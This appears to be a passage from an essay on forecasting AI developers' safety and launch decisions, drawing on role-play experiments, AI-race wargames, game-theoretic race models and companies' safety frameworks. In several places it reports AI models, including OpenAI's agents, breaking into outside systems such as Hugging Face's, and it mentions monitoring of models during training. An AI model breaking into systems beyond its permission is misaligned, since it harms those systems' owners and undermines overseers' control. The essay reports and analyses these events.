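Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample. Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists on all eight, which Green calculates would happen by luck about four times in a thousand, but its accuracy ranged from 29% for the artists to 90% for the Euphrates. The takeover battle is the closest of the eight to a contest between rival firms, but the result there was weak. Four of ten simulations ended as the real takeover did. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so it would get four or more out of ten right in more than one try in five.

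The task in the experiments was also easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight conflicts, Green listed the possible decisions after the dispute was over, so he could make sure the list included the actual outcome or something close to it. Someone forecasting a developer's next move can't be sure that their list includes it. In 2005, Green could find no comparisons of these methods except his own and Armstrong's, and both researchers recommend role playing.

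Green's experiments tested what game theorists predict when somebody sends them a description of a dispute, rather than game theory itself. He did not pay the game theorists, many spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast, and he saw no sign that they had built formal models. A busy company would probably get the same kind of forecast from a consultant, but a carefully built model might do better.

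Each simulation produces one outcome, whereas a course-of-action forecast needs a probability for each. A forecaster can get these probabilities by treating the simulation's result as an indicator. In the invented case of the AI developer with a launch due by 31 March, "public release with weaker safeguards" had a probability of 0.06. Suppose a group acts out the decision and ends with that release. Suppose also that such groups reproduce the real outcome 62% of the time, and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the other four courses. In 1,000 situations like this, the developer would weaken its safeguards in 60, and the simulation would correctly predict this in 37 of them. It would also wrongly predict it in 89 of the other 940. The new probability is therefore 37/126, or 0.29. With the 40% accuracy of the takeover simulations, it would be 0.15. Both figures are much higher than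 0.06, but they are still well below 0.5, so it would be a serious mistake to announce on the strength of the simulation that the developer would *probably* weaken its safeguards.

### Structured techniques and simple arithmetic

Intelligence agencies prefer techniques that an analyst can use alone, such as analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts use a table to mark whether evidence is consistent with each explanation. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested this technique on working analysts. One group had recently learned it and used it to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. An untrained group from the same cohort was slightly more accurate.

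Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019, *Applied Cognitive Psychology*) found that trained analysts using the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that the technique reduced their bias towards a favoured hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. The two papers share two authors and a similar design, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

Dhami and colleagues point out that the technique does not account for how probable each hypothesis was at the start, a weakness that matters a good deal when forecasting developers' decisions. Suppose that nine in ten of a company's past delays came from ordinary engineering trouble and one in ten from a safety problem. A new delay comes with evidence that is three times as likely under a safety problem as under engineering trouble. An analyst who counts inconsistencies will lean towards safety. But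 the odds of a safety problem have only risen from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25, so engineering trouble is still more likely.

Mandel and colleagues had much more success correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. Analysts often give probabilities that don't add up to 1. If someone gives four competing hypotheses 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 1.4, and the smallest correction (measured in squared differences) takes 0.1 from each. Correcting the answers this way and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging works because people err in different directions. If the right answer is 0.30 and two analysts say 0.10 and 0.40, their errors are 0.20 and 0.10, but the average of their answers, 0.25, is off by only 0.05.

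The experimental task had a right answer that the researchers could calculate, and the analysts all had the same evidence. Outsiders who forecast an AI company's decisions often rely on the same few press reports. If those reports are wrong, everyone errs in the same direction and averaging the forecasts removes little of the error. Averaging still takes almost no effort, and Mandel (2019) recommends that intelligence agencies examine it closely, along with recalibration, which means adjusting a forecaster's numbers according to how often similar forecasts came true.

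### The record of working intelligence analysts

A large study of real intelligence forecasts found that experts forecast well, although the results so far suggest that they are poor at this work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that one strategic assessment unit had made over about six years. They measured calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether events that happen had received higher probabilities than events that don't). The analysts did very well on both, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

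When the analysts' probabilities were inaccurate, they were usually too cautious, as when an analyst gives a 75% chance to events that happen 90% of the time. In an article for the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Mandel writes that this is unsurprising, because people who are usually right have little room to be overconfident. He was more surprised that the analysts were even more underconfident on harder questions.

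Easy questions can make forecasters look more skilled than they are. Policy Options quotes a forecast that gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Countries rarely do this, so suppose that an analyst makes 100 such forecasts, always at 0.10, and two wars break out. The Brier score is 0.02 × 0.81 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.026, which looks far better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 0.5. But an amateur who knew only that about 2% of such pairs go to war in six months would do slightly better, scoring 0.020 by saying 0.02 every time.

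Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this objection on a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and found no support for it. For instance, the forecasts presented as key judgements were as good as the rest. This only partly answers the objection, because an important judgement can also be easy, as the forecast about war was. The set also covered only questions that the analysts' reports had addressed. And the researchers could convert the wording of only 2,013 forecasts into numbers, so they did not score the vaguest ones.

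These findings are compatible with Green and Armstrong's because the forecasting tasks were different. Intelligence analysts follow the same countries for years, and many of their questions ask whether the present situation will continue, whereas Green's participants read a short account of an unfamiliar dispute that was about to be settled. Forecasts about AI developers include both kinds of question. "Will Anthropic publish the weights of its best model this month?" is easy to answer, and anyone who answers it every month will build up an impressive record. Accuracy is better judged on cases where a company really had to choose, though there will be few of them.

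### What executives expect of competitors

Companies seldom do this kind of forecasting themselves. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) reports three exploratory studies of how managers make decisions. Managers considered what competitors had done and might do, but rarely how a competitor would react to the decision they were about to make. Asked why, other experienced managers and specialists in competitive intelligence said the effort involved mattered less than the small benefit, since information about competitors is hard to get and predictions are uncertain.

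The managers may have been right that trying to predict rivals brings little return, if unaided judgement is barely better than guessing. But ignoring rivals can also do harm. In *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, by Montgomery and Clark, teams running imaginary firms in a business simulation reported their own reactions to competitors and the reactions they believed competitors had made to them. They were generally wrong about competitors' reactions, and teams that missed a reaction performed significantly worse. Recognising these past moves ought to have been easier than predicting new ones.

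Managers can also get a good forecast and reject it. Green tells of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its rivals would behave after the government split up the state generator in 1999. Its executives acted out the rival managers in a series of trading simulations. The result was so far from how they thought the market should work that they ignored it, and one of them told Green that it had foretold the future, as the company found out to its cost. (This is one manager's memory, and companies have less reason to tell stories about role plays that misled them.)

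A forecaster should therefore not assume that a developer has worked out how its competitors will respond. Frontier developers may be unusual, because they watch each other closely and some write competitor clauses into their safety policies. Anthropic had an estimate of when others would match Mythos Preview. But that was a forecast of what competitors would do regardless of Anthropic's actions, and the managers in Montgomery and colleagues' studies made forecasts of that kind too. The estimate does not show that Anthropic had considered how OpenAI would react to the restricted launch.

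### Wargames about AI developers

Several organisations now run games in which people play AI companies and governments. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which researchers began to develop in 2018. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that players typically form four teams, two for governments such as the United States and China and two for technology companies, and that a game lasts four to five hours. The teams gather researchers, computing power and data, spy on one another and negotiate as they compete to build what the designers call radically transformative AI.

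*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what recurred in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators, whose answers fell into twelve patterns. Technology companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation was hard and usually came only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Deception was common even after an agreement to slow down. Theft of AI models or of the secrets behind them was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time.

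Patterns that recur in a game are not successful forecasts, even though some of these resemble 2026. Green knew how the football dispute had ended and could count how many groups predicted it correctly, whereas nobody yet knows how the contest in Intelligence Rising will end. The 43 games are also not independent evidence, because they shared a design and a small circle of facilitators. The designers set out to model a race, so it is unsurprising that the players raced. They also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which a game can do well even if it predicts badly. According to the paper, casting was a minor problem too, since even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

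The twelve patterns also leave out a case that a forecaster in 2026 needed, in which a company slows down by itself after its own AI has caused trouble, as OpenAI did in September 2026. The facilitators say that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of events, which is true but too general for estimating the probability of a pause by a certain date.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a similar exercise based on *AI 2027*, its account of how AI might develop very quickly. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one game for about a dozen people, in which one person played the US president, another played the whole AI safety community and the writer played a rogue AI. The project does not appear to have published a tally of how its games end. It also drew on around 25 such exercises when writing *AI 2027*, so later games that start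 from that scenario cannot independently confirm it. The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of games about advanced AI, which its *"Day After" AGI Games* presents as preparation for crises. Those games should be judged by whether officials respond better to a real crisis afterwards.

### Language models as role players

Language models could make simulated interaction take far less labor. Green's first study needed about six people for each simulated forecast, while software can run the same meeting a thousand times overnight. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some recent wargames use AI. But this doesn't show that the models' decisions are good forecasts of what human executives will do, and the 62% figure for student groups can't be assumed to apply to the models.

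Green's old conflicts would make a poor test because a model's training data may include how the football strike ended, or even Green's papers. A fair test would use decisions that companies made after the training data ends, record every forecast before the decision, and compare the simulation with simply asking the same model for a prediction. If one model writes the lines for every executive, the simulation may be closer to thinking in roles, which did not help people, than to interaction. A thousand runs of that model will share the same tendencies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten groups of students. The model's information about a chief executive also comes largely from public statements, which are a poor guide to how much the company will give up for safety.

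### What carries over to AI companies

Simulated interaction, the method that worked best, seems to work even when there are few parties and they deal with one another repeatedly, as AI developers do. Five of Green's eight conflicts were like this, and the parties in them also knew each other well. On those five, simulated interaction was right 58% of the time on average, compared with 30% for both the game theorists and the students who used their own judgement, and 27% for guessing.

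In most of those conflicts, however, the parties bargained with each other or at least made open demands. Rival AI developers mostly don't. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic do not meet to settle when each will launch. A decision to delay a launch comes from an argument within one company, between the people responsible for safety, products, research and money. So it may be better to act out the rival's leadership meeting than the race between companies. Green's conflicts included one such internal dispute, in which managers at British Steel disagreed about whether to buy expensive new plants. Simulations predicted the decision 59% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 22% for the game theorists.

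The conflict that Armstrong left out is even closer to a safety decision. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about a profitable medicine linked to deaths. Comparing Green's averages with and without this case shows that game theorists and role players both predicted the decision correctly around 80% of the time, while people using their own judgement did so only about a third of the time. This was the game theorists' one great success, and it came in a case where a single company weighed its profits against a danger to others, with no opponent to respond to. It is only one case, but it suggests that some safety decisions may be fairly predictable from the company's interests, if the forecaster knows what the board knows.

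Green's role players received an accurate summary of the dispute, which he checked in one case with the people involved. An outsider forecasting a frontier developer's decision usually doesn't have such a summary. A group that acts out a meeting at an AI company has to be told whether the safety tests found a serious problem, and the organiser can only guess. The organiser should therefore run the exercise under both assumptions. Suppose the meeting ends in a delay in six of ten runs when the tests found a serious problem and in one of ten when they did not. If the chance of a serious finding is 0.3, the probability of a delay is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.25. If the chance is 0.6, the probability of a delay is 0.40. Running more simulations won't show which figure is right.

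## What formal models say about rivals who cannot see each other

The game theorists in Green's experiments seem to have relied on judgement rather than formal models. A formal model specifies the players and each one's options, knowledge and goals. Researchers then work out which choices go together, usually by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Researchers have built several such models of AI developers since 2013. The models' predictions differ on whether a developer that learns more about its rivals will take more care or less, which matters a great deal to a forecaster.

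### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the J. Scott Armstrong of the role-playing experiments.) Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

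If two bitter rivals (e = 1, µ = 2) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 but neither team knows either number, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but the added accident risk would cancel that gain.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. In this example, that is x/2, so the stronger team chooses 0.75, wins, and runs a 25% risk.

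If both teams know both numbers, the leader's safety is the gap between them divided by the enmity, again up to 1. The gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the leader were more careful, the other team could overtake it. For example, if the leader chose 0.5, the other team could choose just under 0.2, win the race, and have nearly a 20% chance of success instead of none. When the leader chooses 0.3, the other team would have to give up safety altogether just to draw level.

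If the capabilities had been 1.5 and 0.3, public knowledge would have removed the danger. The leader could have been fully safe because the weaker team could not have caught up, however careless it was. With private knowledge, the leader would still have run a 25% risk because it would not have known how far ahead it was. The risks below are calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams could be randomly assigned.

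| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but companies that test their own models can hardly remain ignorant, so the practical comparison is between private and public knowledge. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge for the two bitter rivals, but less dangerous when enmity is lower and capability matters less. With five bitter rivals, roughly the number of American frontier developers, it makes almost no difference whether knowledge is public or private.

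The forecast is that a real developer will cut its safety work when it learns that a hostile rival is level with it, for instance when AISI publishes similar test results for both companies' models. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on developers' actual decisions. Its weakest assumption is that even the smallest lead wins everything, which is why the two rivals in the example compete so hard over a gap of 0.3.

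### How much a small lead is worth

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, kept most of this set-up but let luck affect the result. (A later version appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024.) With two teams, the chance that the one with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 86% chance if m is 6. As m grows without limit the chance approaches 100%, which is the earlier model.

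Teams that learn each other's capabilities cut safety if they are close and become safer if they are far apart. In a decisive race, the added risk from close teams outweighs the reduction from teams that are far apart. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains less, and teams that know they are far apart become much safer. Teams that know only their own capability respond less, because they can never rule out that the other team is just behind. For the values that Emery and colleagues plot (µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Even then the difference may be small, because with the same values and a fully decisive race, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% in both cases. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than public or private knowledge.

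Whether a forecaster should worry about public knowledge therefore depends on how decisive the race is. Emery and colleagues suggest that it is more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less so if researchers don't know which ideas will work. The race is probably not very decisive over the next six months. A company that launches a few weeks after its rival still finds customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in September 2026. If the race is indeed not very decisive, published comparisons of developers' models should usually make them more careful. The exception would be two companies that are nearly level and believe that whoever is first will stay first.

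The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When losing teams can cause one too, teams choose less safety, partly because each relies on the others to be careful. This version seems closer to what happened in 2026, when models from three different companies broke into outside systems. But each team still chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real developer can adjust when it sees what its rival does.

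These predictions are also untested. The closest evidence comes from the Intelligence Rising games, where Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that secret thefts often caught players off guard late in the game, when they believed they were succeeding. This shows that hidden actions matter to players in simulated AI races, but the facilitators' recollections can't show whether hiding rivals' capabilities changes how much safety players give up. A proper test would run the same game many times, with those capabilities visible in some runs and hidden in others.

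Sharing discoveries has different effects from sharing how good one's models are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative version, three racing labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because no lab could get ahead. Real developers mostly publish their models' scores and keep their methods secret. They therefore learn how close the race is, which raises the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, and still have a reward for winning.

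### Why a rival may ignore a true warning

Developers also have private information about danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing labs, each with an early-warning system that only it can read. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

A lab that receives a warning from a competitor has reason to doubt it, because the competitor would gain if the lab stopped work over a problem that didn't exist. The warning is an indicator, like the postponed briefing in the earlier example, and this doubt makes it less diagnostic.

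Suppose the receiver put the probability of danger at 0.10 before the warning, and the other lab would warn of a real danger 80% of the time. If the receiver believes the lab would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when there is no danger, the warning raises the probability of danger to 0.47. If it suspects the lab would exaggerate and raise a false alarm half the time, the warning raises the probability only to 0.15. A lab that shows only its most alarming results adds to this suspicion, and according to the paper, such selective disclosure can undermine trust in shared evidence. A warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify it.

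The paper's other result is a "hysteresis trap." In physics, hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. In this trap, labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act jointly.

Another invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10, the same stakes the government faced in the earlier example. The threshold for starting it is again a probability of 0.1. If starting it also means falling behind a rival that carries on, at a cost of 4 more units, the threshold rises to 0.5. At a probability of 0.3, each lab would start its project if it expected the other to do the same (leaving aside what it could gain by pulling ahead), but neither will start alone, even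 if both privately agree about the danger.

The formal model implies that one developer's announcement of a danger will seldom be enough to make another pause. A pause is more likely if the other developer will soon have a comparable AI model. If OpenAI had nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in April, as reported, it could soon test for itself whether such a model was as dangerous as Anthropic said, while a company a year behind would have had to take Anthropic's word.

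The model's assumption that warnings come only from the labs is the one most likely to fail. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and AISI has no product to sell, so neither has a competitor's motive to exaggerate. The paper applies its method for scoring warnings to a published safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough. This example shows how to use the method but doesn't test whether labs discount warnings as the model predicts.

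*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. It finds that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race, even if the players took the threat more seriously afterwards. The race would speed up if players rated their own odds above their rival's, because a company that thinks itself the safest builder of a dangerous technology has a stronger reason to get there first when the danger grows. In the model, a disaster would slow the race if it were severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause. A forecaster should therefore look at how an incident changes a company's costs as well as how much it frightens people.

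### When tied companies pause

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed whenever they like. Each chooses between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing flat out, and both see how capable the other is. Meanwhile safety research and other preparations advance at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than racing. While the more capable firm is at or below the level that safety has reached, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow with the distance. Before a disaster, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

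exp(αA − βB),

so its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. The constant α is larger than β, which means that both firms gain when they advance together.

The result depends on an average level of danger along the racing path, the effective hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Keeping pace with safety would earn them less than racing, so nothing can hold them to it.
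- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slowed.

One example in the paper uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. So more danger favours restraint at the safety line.

In the pacing equilibrium, two tied firms below the safety line race until they reach it, then advance at the speed it moves. If they are already slightly above the line, both pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race, because a long pause would mean giving up growth while still exposed to the danger from models that already exist.

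This is why more danger doesn't always make a pause more likely. Suppose two tied firms are 0.12 above the safety line, so at g = ½ safety takes 0.24 units of time to catch up. The table applies the paper's formulas and its discount rate of 3 to a constant risk. Values are multiples of the firms' current rate of profit.

| Disaster rate | Chance of surviving the wait | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
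|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.165 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.0449 | 0.0455 |

At a rate of 0.9, the firms race because growth is worth the risk. At 5, they pause. At 20, they will almost certainly not survive the wait, so they race to earn more until the disaster comes, though racing is only slightly better than pausing.

A forecaster should therefore ask how long a developer thinks the repair will take, as well as how serious the problem is. A developer is more likely to pause for a flaw that engineers can fix in six weeks than for a more serious one that nobody knows how to fix.

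Pacing is harder to sustain when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The threat that the rival will then race too is what sustains pacing, and it deters less when the response comes late. With the same values and a constant disaster rate of 0.6, pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about 0.09 units of time. At a rate of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61. Pacing can survive any delay if the disaster rate is above the upper cutoff, but can't survive even without a delay if the rate is below the lower one.

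So learning about a rival has the opposite effect here to the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the two teams were bitter rivals. Those teams learned how strong the other was before making a one-time choice, whereas the firms in this model learn whether the other has kept to its side of an arrangement, and they can respond. A leaked test score is information about a rival's strength, and regular reports on what a rival is training are information about whether it is keeping to the arrangement.

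The model is too recent for anyone to have tested it properly. Its weakest assumption is probably that both firms know where the safety line is and how dangerous crossing it would be. Developers disagree about both, and some have learned of break-ins by their own models months after they happened. The model also makes restraint look easier by including only two firms. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, and an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind a Chinese developer. In Gan's model, too, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows.

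### Why two equilibria leave the forecast open

When the danger is in the middle range, a forecaster could know every parameter of Fudenberg and Koh's model (the profits, the hazard, the speed of safety research) and still not know whether the firms will race.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model, arguing that racing adds dangers that the racer also faces and may not bring complete domination.

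Suppose they are right and racing alone is worth only 2.5. A company should now hold back if it expects its rival to do so, since 3 is more than 2.5, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, since 2 is more than 0. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects of the other. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is better only when q is above 0.8. Two companies that both prefer a joint slowdown will therefore race if each is only 70% sure that the other will hold back.

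One company can't necessarily end a race by slowing down first. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader whose rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing at once. The loss from slowing down is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to sustain the racing equilibrium. Gan likewise finds that one lab's restraint doesn't slow the others, because each still gains as much from speeding up.

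The forecaster has to choose between the two outcomes using evidence from outside the model, such as how the companies behaved last time or what their leaders have said to each other in public. The model is still useful for forecasting the two decisions jointly. If the two outcomes look equally likely, each company has a 50% chance of holding back. Treating the decisions as independent would give a 25% chance that both do, but the model gives 50%, and no chance that only one does. Real companies won't match each other so exactly, but multiplying the two probabilities will probably still underestimate the chance of joint pauses and joint races. Forecasters should also revise one company's forecast substantially when the other company moves.

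### Actions that show intention

A company that intends to hold back needs its rival to believe it, and so does a company that is only pretending. Saying so costs both of them the same. Economists call an action a costly signal when it separates the two, which requires that

cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere one.

Suppose a company gains 10 units if a competitor believes it is holding back, because the competitor will slow down in return. A company that makes a public promise loses 0.1 units whether or not it is sincere, so the promise reveals almost nothing. If it gives outside evaluators permanent access to unreleased models, a company that is really holding back might lose 3 units through staff time and leaks. A company racing in secret might lose 15, because the evaluators would expose its lead, so only the sincere company would benefit from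 granting access.

The same reasoning shows how far an action should move a forecast. The invented developer in the earlier examples had a 0.20 probability of not launching by 31 March. A statement that safety comes first would hardly change that. Suppose instead that the developer lets customers cancel the contracts they signed for the new model. A company about to launch would lose sales by doing this and gain nothing. If 40% of companies that are going to delay would do it, but only 2% of companies that are about to launch, the probability of not launching rises to 0.83.

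An expensive action can still reveal little about a company's intentions. A company that is short of computing power gives up little by restricting a model it couldn't have served to everyone, and the publicity may make up for the rest. That is why people argued about Anthropic's motives after the restricted launch of Mythos Preview. Delaying a product also reveals little if it wasn't ready anyway. The forecaster needs to estimate how much a company without the claimed intention would have lost by taking the same action.

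A company's call for regulation is weaker evidence of future restraint than it looks. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that would certainly race still prefers a payoff of 3 to one of 2, so it would sincerely support a rule that bound everyone. Its support shows that it would accept a joint slowdown, but is hardly any evidence that it will slow down alone.

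Access for outside evaluators is a better signal, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that it also lets rivals detect a secret race sooner. But it works only if the evaluators can tell competitors what they find, as far as the law allows. Amodei's September 2026 promise of such access required little of Anthropic when he made it. Evaluators working inside the company, with the right to publish without its approval, would be stronger evidence.

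## What published safety policies predict

A frontier developer's safety policy is a conditional forecast of its own decisions: if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will add a safeguard or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares early policies from three developers. All three companies set conditions for halting development if their safeguards proved insufficient, and left themselves free to revise the policy.

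Suppose the invented developer with a launch due by 31 March has promised to stop work on any model that can break into well-defended networks unaided. A forecaster might give a 0.3 probability that the model can do this, 0.7 that the company would then declare it, and 0.8 that it would then stop. The probability of a stop by this route is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.17. A forecaster who took the promise literally would assume that the company was certain to declare the capability and stop, and would give 0.30.

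### The policies now in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

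OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's advice, and the board can reverse the decision. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the company keeps the older text for its own approach.

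Google DeepMind is on the third version of its policy, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal councils review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and finds it unclear which of these councils could stop a launch against the executives' wishes.

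The index also finds that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, classed a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", which is a very demanding condition. Meta has since published a fuller version.

| Developer | Trigger | Promised response | Who decides | Discretion left |
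|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt | Chief executive; the board can reverse | OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt |
| Anthropic | Mostly qualitative capability thresholds | Risk reports and safety roadmaps; a pause only with a significant lead | Management; in the 2025 version, high-risk cases went to the board and a separate trust | What counts as a significant lead |
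| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold | Response plan and recommended security level | Internal councils | Lower security if similar public models have less |
| Meta (2025 version) | Catastrophe impossible without this model | Pause pledge, since weakened | Management, without outside audit | Whether another model would have been enough |
| xAI | Capability thresholds | None that binds a release | Management | Almost complete |

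Governments can also override these policies. According to the index, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its June 2026 release, which nobody could have predicted from Anthropic's policy.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting its framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

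Some new rules were already in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for code that models write, and automated monitoring of OpenAI's more capable models whenever they have access to tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

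OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its April 2025 framework by the end of November. Forecasters therefore have to combine the old thresholds with rules scattered across several posts. OpenAI can change those rules more quietly than it can change a formal policy.

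In the old framework, OpenAI expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. That prediction has already failed, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level on 1 September, before OpenAI had made the update.

The instruction to halt was a better predictor. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) treats the August pause as the one OpenAI had promised in the framework, and as its first over safety, though some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. The phrase "halt further development" alone suggested a complete stop, but the rest of the framework suggested a more limited one. The halt ends once OpenAI has specified its own safeguards, and the advisory group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

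### Competitor clauses

Several developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found explicit or implicit references to competitors' models in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks published by October 2025.

The clauses rest on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, in this case a competitor's model. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's poorly protected model, strict safeguards on an equally capable one may prevent very little harm. Williams and colleagues point out that this argument would sound odd in other industries, since no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

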